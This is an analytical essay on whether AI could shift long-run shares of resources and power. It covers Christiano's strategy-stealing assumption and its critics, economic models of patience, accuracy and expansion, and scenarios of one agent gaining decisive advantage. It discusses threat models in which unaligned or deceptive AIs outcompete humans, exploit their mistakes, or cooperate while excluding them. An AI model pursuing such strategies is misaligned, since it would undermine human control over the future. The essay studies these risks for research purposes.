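Reckless agents may gain an advantage by using productive but dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid. Christiano thinks this is a small problem, because it seems much easier to cause human extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. When a reader pointed out that some people might want to kill everyone, he agreed that they would also have an advantage. Agents may also differ in how easily they cooperate. Unaligned AIs with precisely defined goals might form one very efficient coalition by agreeing on an explicit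 compromise, while humans who are still working out what they want fail to form 99 equally efficient coalitions. Christiano expects this advantage to be limited, because it can't exceed the efficiency gained from cooperating, and people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways to work together.

Christiano also mentions the possibility that many civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations. Affecting the results of those simulations could then be an important part of our influence, alongside settling space. This would make the best strategy very hard to identify, but he sees no particular reason why humans could not use it.

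The last failure is that humans care about many things besides the long-run future. Suppose an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources invests all of them in future influence, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI then makes about 9 percent of the total investment and can expect about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the human majority might partly recover, for example by taxing savers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about AI safety, replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

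Christiano concludes that the assumption is accurate enough to use as a starting point, though not strictly true. He adds that a majority doesn't have to rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. A reviewer of his argument found the same list persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false. Neither had good estimates of how large the failures would be. But most of the failures on the list help unaligned AI more than humans, so the 99 percent in Christiano's example looks optimistic unless the majority actively restrains its rivals.

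### First strikes and human mistakes

A commenter objected that copying does not help against a rival that can eliminate its opponents. If two gunfighters are equally fast, one who waits to copy the other's strategy will be shot before he can draw. The commenter believed that current technology heavily favours attack, and that a group with only 0.25 percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning. Humans with 99 percent could crush such a group, but they might not know that it existed.

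Another reader replied that the assumption only requires humans to have some strategy as good as the AI's, not to wait and copy it. Taylor's framework supports this reply up to a point. Suppose 100 equally powerful groups are equally likely to strike first, and whoever does takes everything. Each group has a 1 percent chance of winning, so the 99 human groups still have an expected share of 99 percent, even though the outcome is all or nothing.

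The average does change if the groups differ in what they are willing to do or what they know. An AI might be willing to kill almost everyone, whereas most humans would not, and humans can't plan a strike against an enemy they haven't noticed. A defender of Christiano pointed out that his list already covers such cases under human fragility, recklessness and other preferences. That fairly answers the charge that he overlooked them, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely. If the commenter's estimate of 0.25 percent is roughly right, starting shares are a poor guide to who wins.

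Dai raised a different problem, which is that humans make mistakes. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means letting humans correct and control them. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also go along with the user's mistakes, so it will lose to an unaligned AI that plans far ahead and exploits those mistakes. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see the opponent gaining better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every move.

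Christiano replied that he had in mind broader instructions than "start a car company." The user would tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the profits, or to acquire influence that the user could use later. The AI could then use all its skill to decide how. If the user expected a rival's resources to be more valuable, the AI would serve the user better by acquiring the same ones.

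Dai worried that Christiano's reply used "short-term preferences" in two senses, a narrow one to argue that the AI would be safe and a broad one to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano explained that he meant what users would want on reflection, and agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing. His reply therefore assumes that alignment has largely succeeded. It also doesn't protect people who misuse the technology, and Christiano was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

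### Is the assumption useful?

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* argues that Taylor's theorems give the assumption little support, because the first concerns a very specific kind of game and the second requires a large coalition that already knows its opponents' strategies. A superhuman AI may be able to do things that humans cannot, and if it is deceptive, humans will not know which strategy to copy. The paper argues that overcoming these obstacles would mean solving most of the alignment problem, so the assumption does not break that problem into easier parts.

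According to the critique, the idea still has some value because many contests depend mainly on one resource. In the computer game StarCraft, for example, the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run. The critique also describes an example from Hubinger in which values compete inside a single AI that developers train both to make money for Google and to put the world in a good position. If making money is easier to optimise for, the system may do that and neglect the other goal, so good values could lose influence even without a rival AI.

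A commenter on the critique found it perfectly plausible that humans with half of the relevant resources would keep half of the future, provided they could do everything that unaligned AIs could do. But he considered that assumption more or less totally false, because he thought humans quarrel, follow laws and taboos, and may make their AI systems less capable to make them safe.

Another critic focused on the fixed prize in Taylor's games and gave an example in which the players can destroy the prize. Two developers, A and B, are racing to build a technology, and at most one can win. A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's victory, and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to anything else. A moves first and can rush, wait or surrender. Rushing gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of causing the disaster. If A waits,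 B has the same three options, and if both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely.

If A waits, B will rush, because rushing gives B a 60 percent chance of victory, worth 1.8 to B, while waiting gives it a 50 percent chance, worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so it surrenders, which is worth 2 to A. Rushing is worth only 1.8 to A, and waiting is worth 1.2 (a 60 percent chance of an outcome A values at 2). The two developers have the same options and the same odds when they rush, but B wins everything because it doesn't care whether its failure also ruins A's prospects. No disaster happens, so an observer who looked only for waste would miss the problem.

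In reply, a defender said that if alignment were almost completely solved, people who care mainly about the long run would be competing for something close to a fixed prize, with a few exceptions such as physical catastrophes that destroy everything. Another participant said that people who invoke the strategy-stealing assumption usually want to know why it fails in a particular situation and how much the failure matters. This is a more modest use of the assumption, and critics' examples can improve it.

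### Values with a competitive advantage

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what could go wrong even if alignment succeeded. He expects AI to eventually outcompete biological humans at almost every kind of work, but this would not necessarily make human values uncompetitive. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work in service of the parents' values. AI systems could likewise do all the work while humans decided what it was for. An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI pursue its users' goals. Carlsmith worries that even if this tax fell to zero, some goals might still be a disadvantage in competition.

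He distinguishes this problem from negative-sum competition, in which everyone ends up worse off than under an agreement they could have made. In an arms race, for example, both sides may prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else. An agreement can solve this kind of problem because everyone wants to avoid the waste, but the parties still need a way to make their promises credible.

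A simple model from the debate over strategy-stealing shows how costly such competition could be. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one by using up part of what they have. If A uses up c_A and B uses up c_B, A's final holdings are

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

Each player does best by using up 0.25 if the other does the same. They then split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each, but they could have had 1 each by agreeing to split it without a race. The race uses up a quarter of the total and leaves each player with half of what remains. Negative-sum competition can therefore destroy much of the future's value without changing anyone's share. The model may exaggerate the waste, however. One participant in the debate believed that a civilisation could send huge numbers of space probes at nearly the maximum possible speed using a tiny fraction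 of its resources, so it would have little reason to spend more.

Carlsmith considers conflict much harder to resolve with "locusts", his term for agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let its owner reach the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people or paperclips would not burn it, because they need it for something. Locusts would, and they would refuse any agreement to stop, because they want to burn resources. They would also refuse to end an arms race if they enjoyed building weapons.

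Less extreme agents can have an advantage too. An agent that is willing to lie or steal has options that an honest agent lacks. If the most competitive strategy involves exploitation or suffering, anyone who avoids these things will be less competitive. Agents that don't care whether their successors share their values can skip the work of making sure they do, and agents that spend little time reflecting may act sooner, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Carlsmith also cautions against inferring from about a hundred years of success that liberal democracies will always be competitive.

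Since agreement won't work with locusts, the usual proposal is to limit competition. Governments might ban the creation of locust-like agents, or restrict reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening. Authorities strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian or incompetent, or end discovery and growth.

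He also concedes that his argument is easy to make if he can choose a rival from all possible values, since at least one almost certainly has some advantage over good values. That rival may never exist. Which competitor wins also depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

A commenter on the talk thought that Carlsmith overestimated the damage locusts would do. If defenders have the advantage in space warfare, other agents can keep the galaxies they hold, however fast the locusts expand elsewhere. The commenter put the chance of a defensive advantage at perhaps 80 percent and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. This estimate assumes that nearly everything is lost if defence fails and almost nothing if it holds. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Carlsmith suggests that a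 universe of locusts might still contain some consciousness and cooperation, in which case losing to them would not be a total loss. And even if nobody could take a galaxy by force, locusts might still win the race for unclaimed ones.

The 80 percent figure is the commenter's personal guess, and the commenter still wanted serious precautions while the answer is uncertain. The figure also applies only to war in space. The person who raised the first-strike objection was talking about present-day technology on Earth, where he thought attackers had a large advantage. Both could be right, in which case a group's share of resources would be most at risk before space settlement begins and fairly secure for whoever still held it afterwards.

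## Economic models of how shares grow and shrink

A holder's share of resources rises when its resources grow faster than everyone else's, even if it takes nothing from them. Economists have studied this for almost a century, mostly to explain who ends up owning a country's capital and whose beliefs set its asset prices. Their models show which kinds of agent increase their share, and roughly how long it takes.

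### The share-growth equation

Let gᵢ be the rate at which the resources of holder i grow. Its share wᵢ is those resources divided by the total. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom, and the total grows at the weighted average rate ḡ = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ. The share therefore changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

Biologists use the same formula, which they call the replicator equation, for types that compete within a population. A holder gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly, even if its resources are increasing.

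Suppose one holder has 1 percent of all resources and its share of them grows by 10 percent a year in absolute size, while the other 99 percent grows by 5 percent. The ratio of the small holder's resources to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 4.8 percent, every year. The small holder has about 9 percent of the total after 50 years, half after about 99 years, and 99 percent after about 198.

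Growth rates affect shares only through the gap between them. If AI added 20 percentage points to everyone's growth, it would transform the economy, but shares would change no faster than before. If AI multiplied every growth rate by ten, the gap would widen too, and shares would change faster. The table shows what remains of a 50 percent share when its holder grows more slowly than the holder of the other half.

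| Growth gap per year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 49% | 48% | 38% |
| 1 percentage point | 38% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 8% | 0.7% | almost nothing |

A holder's growth rate is the return on its investments minus the fraction of its wealth it spends on other things. Growth rates can therefore differ because some holders save more, some invest better, or some will give up almost anything to expand. There are separate models of whether faster AI progress could let one holder outgrow everyone else combined.

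### Patience

An agent's discount rate is the percentage by which it marks down a benefit for each year of delay, so a more impatient agent has a higher rate. In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that in a society of patient and impatient households, the patient ones would eventually own all the capital.

The simplest case uses logarithmic utility, which means that a household gains equally from every doubling of its consumption. Without wages, such a household spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. If the interest rate is r, the wealth of a household with a discount rate of 1 percent grows at r − 1 percent a year, and that of a household with a discount rate of 3 percent grows at r − 3 percent. The gap is 2 percentage points at any interest rate. If the two start with equal wealth, the household with the lower discount rate has 99 times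 as much as the other after about 230 years.

Both households could still get richer in absolute terms if the interest rate stayed above 3 percent. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that a constant interest rate divides households into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence level. But in a whole economy, the interest rate falls as capital accumulates, until it matches the discount rate of the most patient household. Every other household then spends more than its capital earns.

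Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, showed that the most patient households own all the capital once such an economy settles down. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramseyʼs conjecture*, went further, proving that an economy with a single good and no household borrowing always approaches the same steady state, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. The impatient households still earn wages, so they do not starve. If machines replaced nearly all human labour, wages would offer much less protection, and a household's share of capital would be close to its share of total income.

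This affects one of the exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano treated the human habit of spending on things other than long-run influence as a one-time loss. That is correct if people set aside a fixed amount for themselves and invest the rest as an AI would. If they spend 2 percent of their wealth every year and the AI spends nothing, the loss recurs, and an AI that starts with 1 percent of all resources catches up with them in about 230 years. Actual spending could fall between these two cases. A comfortable life that costs 2 units a year takes 2 percent of a person's wealth if they have 100 units, but only 0.02 percent if they have 10,000. Human impatience may therefore matter less as people get richer, provided their wants don't grow with their wealth.

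Ramsey's outcome also depends on who enters the economy. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy where new agents with no wealth keep arriving. The most patient agents may still own everything, but in some cases less patient agents keep some of the capital. This is because the newcomers can keep capital scarce and the interest rate high enough that moderately impatient people save too. Ramsey's outcome can also fail if people become less patient as they grow richer.

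### Accuracy

If two investors save equally but one predicts better, their wealth will still grow at different rates. The market selection hypothesis in economics is the idea that markets shift wealth towards accurate traders.

Suppose two traders have 100 dollars each and bet on whether an event will happen. The first believes that its probability is 0.6, and the second believes that it is 0.5. Both follow the Kelly rule, dividing their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The first trader puts 60 dollars on the event and 40 against it, and the second puts 50 on each side. The traders then split the pot of 200 dollars in proportion to how much each bet on the actual outcome.

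If the event happens, the first trader gets 60/110 of the pot, or 109 dollars, and the second gets 91. Their shares of wealth change from 0.5 each to 0.545 and 0.455. Now consider an observer who begins by thinking that the two traders are equally likely to have the correct probability. After seeing the event, the observer should use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The probability that the first trader is right becomes

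(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.545

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the numbers match in every round, for any number of traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience. Each trader's wealth share changes exactly like the probability that a Bayesian would give to that trader's beliefs. The market price is the wealth-weighted average of all beliefs, 0.55 in the first round. A third trader who bet at the market's odds would get back exactly what they put in. This is why Taylor's user, who buys green and blue solar panels in the same proportions as everyone else, keeps a constant share.

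If the true probability is 0.6, the first trader's wealth grows about 2 percent faster per bet, on average. At that rate, equal wealth becomes a ratio of 99 to 1 after about 228 bets. In a market with one bet a year, the other trader's modest error shrinks their share of wealth about as fast as a discount rate two percentage points higher would. If no trader has the probability right, the one closest to the truth eventually holds almost all the wealth, and prices stay wrong.

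Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Dᵢ

Here βᵢ is the discount factor, meaning how much a benefit next period counts compared with the same benefit now, and Dᵢ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If an event has true probability p and the trader believes it is q, then D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption falls to zero. The economist Alvaro Sandroni had studied similar conditions for survival in 2000.

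Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. Suppose there is one bet a year and the true probability is 0.6. A trader who believes it is 0.5 and has a discount rate of 1 percent scores about −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03. A trader who knows the true probability but has a discount rate of 4 percent scores −0.04. The second trader's share shrinks toward zero, and prices come to reflect the wrong probability of 0.5.

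In these models, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect survival, provided that markets are complete (people can buy a contract on every possible outcome) and total output does not grow too quickly. The second condition is a serious limitation for anyone who expects AI to cause explosive growth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends the results to traders who learn. Other things being equal, the market favours traders who use Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth, and among them it favours those who had fewer possibilities to learn about.

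The same paper shows that the selection result can fail when markets are incomplete. If nobody sells a contract on a disputed event, the trader who understands it better has no way to profit from the other's mistake. A mistake may even help the person who makes it. Someone who overestimates the return on savings, for example, may save more and end up richer than a neighbour with accurate beliefs. Attitudes to risk and consumption start to matter in incomplete markets because they affect whether this happens.

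Markets for the largest questions about AI are very incomplete. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and a question such as whether the first superintelligence will be aligned is settled only once. Market selection works through hundreds of repeated bets, so it could favour agents who predict next year's chip prices well without favouring those who are right about extinction or alignment.

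### Willingness to spend on expansion

The most extreme model of unequal growth concerns the settlement of space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes colonists spreading outwards in a wave from one star system to the next. Small craft, called seeds, land at an "oasis" such as a star, build a colony there, and eventually launch more seeds. The first to land at an unclaimed oasis owns it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists want different things, and their colonies are free to pursue them.

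After enough generations, only colonists who advance at the highest sustainable speed remain at the front of the wave, because all slower ones have fallen behind, whatever their reasons for being slow. Hanson shows that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis at the front then survives to found a new colony, so an oasis might launch a million seeds and lose 999,999 of them. If two survived, some of their descendants could launch earlier or fly farther and would pull ahead, even though more of them would die.

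In the model, if the danger is the same at every point of the journey, colonists at the front should wait to launch seeds until their local economy's growth starts to slow. Extra toughness is also extremely valuable. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives the trip, one in a million will survive when seeds are twice as tough. Once the wave has settled into a steady pattern, colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, so the frontier rewards patience, as Ramsey's economy does.

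Some writers have generalised this argument into the grabby values selection thesis, which holds that agents whose values favour expansion will end up controlling more of the universe. For example, an agent that worries about causing suffering as it spreads may stop to investigate, which delays it relative to an agent that sees only benefits in expansion. The thesis is close to a truism, but people disagree about how large the effect is. Unless a civilisation fixes its values early, selection can have a larger effect within it than between civilisations, because there are more rivals and more generations.

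But many values need not slow a civilisation's expansion. One that wants a universe full of happy people could expand as fast as possible first and create the people later. Its probes would have to carry enormous databases for navigation and construction anyway, so adding instructions about what to do at the end would slow them very little. One rough guess is a trillionth, which would put them 0.01 light-years behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years. That lag would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe, but in ours the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so expansion ends before the lag matters. If propulsion lets everyone travel at nearly the speed of light, moderately and extremely expansionist civilisations will also spread at similar speeds.

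The number of generations also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops. Colonists who launch probes directly at distant galaxies go through only a few generations, so selection has less opportunity to act. If one type of colonist gains 1 percent on its rivals each generation, it is about 10 percent ahead after ten generations but about 21,000 times ahead after a thousand.

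Carlsmith's locusts, which want to burn resources for no further purpose, therefore have a large advantage only if burning a galaxy lets its owner expand much faster than it could otherwise, or if the race lasts for very many generations. The argument for expanding first also depends on colonists being able to stop once the race is over. If their neighbours can attack them, they may have to make weapons with the resources they had saved for happy people.

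### Which values survive competition

In his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander feared that competition would eventually remove everything people care about. He named the forces that drive this process after Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. The essay describes competitors who all want more of one thing and find that they can get it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper and the others die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before but worse off, and the process repeats until nothing is left to give up.

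In one of Alexander's examples, everyone takes a second job to compete for houses, and nobody gets a better house. In another, as the blogger Zvi summarises it in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a population of rats has so little food that the only rats to survive are those that do nothing except compete and consume.

In the share-growth equation, agents that sacrifice a value grow faster than those that keep it, and so gain share. Once every survivor has made the sacrifice, growth rates are equal again and shares stop changing, but the value is gone. How quickly this happens depends on how much the value slows growth. As the table above shows, a value that lowers its holders' annual growth rate by 1 percentage point leaves them with almost no share after five centuries, while one that lowers it by a tenth of a point leaves them with most of their share. Alexander's conclusion therefore follows for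 values that slow growth substantially in a very long competition, but much less clearly for values that slow it only slightly or for short competitions.

One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish. A little goodwill may be enough for people to agree on a way out of a trap like the one with the houses. The argument is less convincing against long-run selection, because if being 5 percent unselfish slows an agent's growth at all, completely selfish agents will gradually gain on the others unless the others act together to stop them.

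The rise of agriculture suggests that such selection has happened before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, supported larger populations, and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. Assadi calls a future that arises this way an evolutionary future.

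Modern life may make competition look weaker than it will be later. Most countries can sustain practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Assadi suggests two reasons why this may not last. First, average incomes are currently far above what people need to survive, which must end if growth stops while populations keep rising. Second, technology now changes so fast that the conditions favouring any set of practices disappear before it can displace all others, but selection will have enough time to produce that result if technology eventually stops advancing.

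Beren Millidge argued the opposite of Alexander's case in a talk at a December 2025 workshop on the post-AGI world in San Diego. He pointed out that plankton have competed intensely for a very long time without one perfect type replacing all the others. Each successful species creates opportunities for others to exploit or counter it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. The equation can produce this pattern if growth rates depend on shares. Suppose one type grows at 8 percent when it is rare, and its growth rate falls linearly to 2 percent as its share rises to 100 percent. If its rivals always grow at 5 percent, its share settles at 50 percent.

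Millidge also argued that competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who do not, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Kindness, justice and liberalism are ways for larger societies to obtain the same benefits. A society of many AI systems might develop similar values if no member is too powerful, if its members gain from trade and can communicate, and if they remember how others have treated them. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, which is why simple rules such as "do not steal" are useful. Millidge acknowledged that AI systems might not meet these conditions, since they may merge instead of trading, or pursue single goals that leave little room for compromise.

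Millidge's critics accepted much of the evolutionary history but drew a different conclusion. One distinguished caring about friends for their own sake from acting friendly because it is useful. A strategic agent drops a habit as soon as it stops being useful, just as a child who relies on lifts from its parents stops asking for them when it grows up. Others asked who would belong to the cooperating group. Humans cooperate with one another far more than with the animals whose land they take, and companies can honour their contracts without being worth caring about for their own sake. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but does not always, and that the cooperation need not include humans.

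That concession matters a great deal for shares. Suppose AI systems that cooperate grow at 8 percent a year, while humans, who are left out, grow at 3 percent. Human wealth then halves relative to theirs about every 14 years, and the human share shrinks faster if the AI systems cooperate better. So Millidge gives a good reason to expect cooperation to survive competition, but the case that human interests will also survive is much weaker.

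Values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage are more likely to survive if the holders can wait to act on them, like the settlers who expand first and create happy people later, because selection cannot remove a value that has not yet affected anyone's behaviour. Waiting doesn't work for values that govern conduct during the competition itself, such as a refusal to lie or to exploit others.

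### What would freeze shares

In the equation, shares stop changing when every holder grows at the same rate. Secure property rights do not guarantee this, because they protect what a holder has, but its share also depends on what others add to theirs. In Ramsey's economy, nobody steals anything, and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. Property rights would keep shares fixed only if there were nothing left to claim and holders did not sell or use up what they owned.

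If all holders invested in the same broad fund, as in Taylor's remedy, they would earn equal returns, and better predictions would give no advantage. They would also have to spend the same fraction of their wealth, or the most patient would still gain share.

An agreement could fix shares directly. In the first example, the small holder grows at 10 percent and the average is 5.05 percent, so a yearly transfer of 4.95 percent of its wealth to the others would keep its share at 1 percent. The holder has little reason to accept this, since it expects to own nearly everything within two centuries. An agreement to divide unclaimed galaxies in proportion to current shares might be easier to reach, because the holders would not have to spend resources on a race. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly argues that the kinds of descendants who settle space will depend on how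 strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, several powers could agree to ban them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that slow growers could safely ignore their rivals. Assuming that the future will be evolutionary if none of these conditions holds, a forecaster can estimate the chance that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these chances. If each is 50 percent, the probability of an evolutionary future is 12.5 percent, but it could be higher because a condition might hold without being used to prevent that future.

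Any such arrangement must also bind holders who do not yet exist. Human institutions have struggled with this because people die and their successors often want different things. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age, could use error correction to keep their goals from drifting, and might be restored from an earlier copy if their goals changed anyway. If people had such systems enforce an agreement about shares, the agreement and any mistakes in it could last far longer than any treaty.

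## Models of whether many agents end as one

Most of the models in the last section gave each holder its own growth rate. If an agent's growth rate rises with its size, a lead can reinforce itself. The leader can also attack its rivals before they catch up. Whether a multipolar world lasts depends largely on these two possibilities and on whether the agents would rather merge.

### What a one-year lead is worth

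Suppose two AI developers follow the same path, with one a year behind. If capability grows by 50 percent a year, the leader is always 1.5 times as capable as the follower.

Suppose that capability speeds up its own growth, so that dx/dt = x². The solution is x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. If the leader reaches that point in year 10 and the follower in year 11, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (11 − t)/(10 − t).

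| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 67% |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 | 92% |

The follower is one year behind throughout, but that year is worth far more at the end than at the beginning.

Real capabilities cannot become infinite. If technology has a ceiling at 10, the leader reaches it in year 9.9 and the follower in year 10.9, after which they are equal again. The leader is at least twice as capable for about 1.8 years. It keeps an advantage after the follower catches up only if it has used that time to take something the follower cannot win back.

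If percentage growth slows as capability rises, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. For example, when capability increases by the same amount every year, an agent with a one-year lead is twice as capable as its rival in year 2, 11 percent more capable in year 10 and 1 percent more capable in year 100. More generally, if capability x grows according to dx/dt = xᵖ, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's rises when p is above 1 and falls when p is below 1.

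All of this assumes that each agent grows only from its own resources. If two agents share everything, so that each one's proportional growth rate equals their combined capability, the ratio of their capabilities never changes, even when growth is explosive. Much of the disagreement about whether one agent will pull ahead is therefore about how much of its growth it can keep to itself.

### Can gradual progress produce a winner?

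*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is continuous and spread across many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but faster. Many people who expect this kind of progress infer that nobody will gain such an advantage, because the frontrunner's rivals will be only slightly weaker and can form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough for world domination since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

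He later decided that this argument contained a serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in ideas. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and one company has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If the world starts producing 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. The lead it needs for dominance has fallen from 30 years to 3, but its actual lead has also fallen by a factor of ten, so it is no closer to achieving it.

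The company could keep its three-year lead if it and its rivals each made all their own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The gap in seconds shrinks greatly if 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars. The wind represents discoveries available to everyone.

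The result depends on how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo still guessed that a single corporation with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also noted that small groups often take control of large ones. In his view, a company could not win a war against the US government, but it might gain control of that government through lobbying, activism and less respectable methods. Christiano, who is often cited for the opposing view, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

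### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking or subverting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether this could happen once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work humans do. AGI and robots would let a country quickly turn more output into more workers, which it cannot do now, and those workers would produce still more output. Forethought thinks this loop could accelerate growth as in the table above, although most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

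If growth rates were proportional to size and each country grew alone, the largest would outgrow the others. But countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters more. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would start out growing three times as fast. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

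A leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

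Cutting off trade would greatly reduce output, because no country can make everything it needs. The equipment for making advanced computer chips, for example, comes from many countries. But if growth is fast enough, the loss is temporary. Suppose a country with 60 percent of world output ends trade and everyone's output falls to a third. The country still has 60 percent of what is left, and it can now grow faster than the rest.

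Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Rivals can copy what the leader had to discover by taking apart a robot or a chip, hacking into a laboratory, or training their own AI on the answers of a system whose maker sells access to it. Competition inside the leading country makes this worse. If several US companies have AGI, each will want to sell its services to German factories, which have the workers and machines that the AI lacks. The new robots and the factories that build the next generation of robots will then be in Germany.

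A government could forbid such sales, but it would make its own citizens poorer to make foreigners poorer still. Forethought considers this most likely if a small group has seized power in the leading country, or if a group of allies wants to outgrow authoritarian rivals and extends the existing export controls on AI chips. It is unsure whether even a determined leader could get above 90 percent.

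A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected far fewer leaks, because once AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the secrets and no human spy can join a company staffed by AIs. The commenter concluded that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. These are large conditions, since other countries would have strong reasons to attack it and to impose an embargo. The point about spies also applies only to research, since a customer could still take apart a robot.

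A majority bloc also has to stay together. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy trade only with one another, they will outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If this continues, the group shrinks to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, neither of whom has a majority. People who foresee this may refuse to join the original 51. Forethought doubts that this prospect would deter a single country, whose government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away, or a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy.

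Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collects the rest will have vastly more than anyone has now. If countries claim it in proportion to their output, the division changes nobody's share. But a country that happens to have 90 percent of output when the claims are made will keep 90 percent of the solar system, even if the others later catch up in technology. If the first to arrive can take everything, a much smaller lead would be enough for one country to dominate permanently.

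Forethought considers whether a company could do the same. It imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of self-replicating machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth of productive capital. If the machinery doubles every month, the company has $512 trillion worth after nine months. If it doubles once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company has only $1.7 trillion worth by then. Forethought later added that the AI would probably be well beyond AGI, which makes faster doubling more plausible. The company would still have to do this without government interference.

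### When feedback makes a lead permanent

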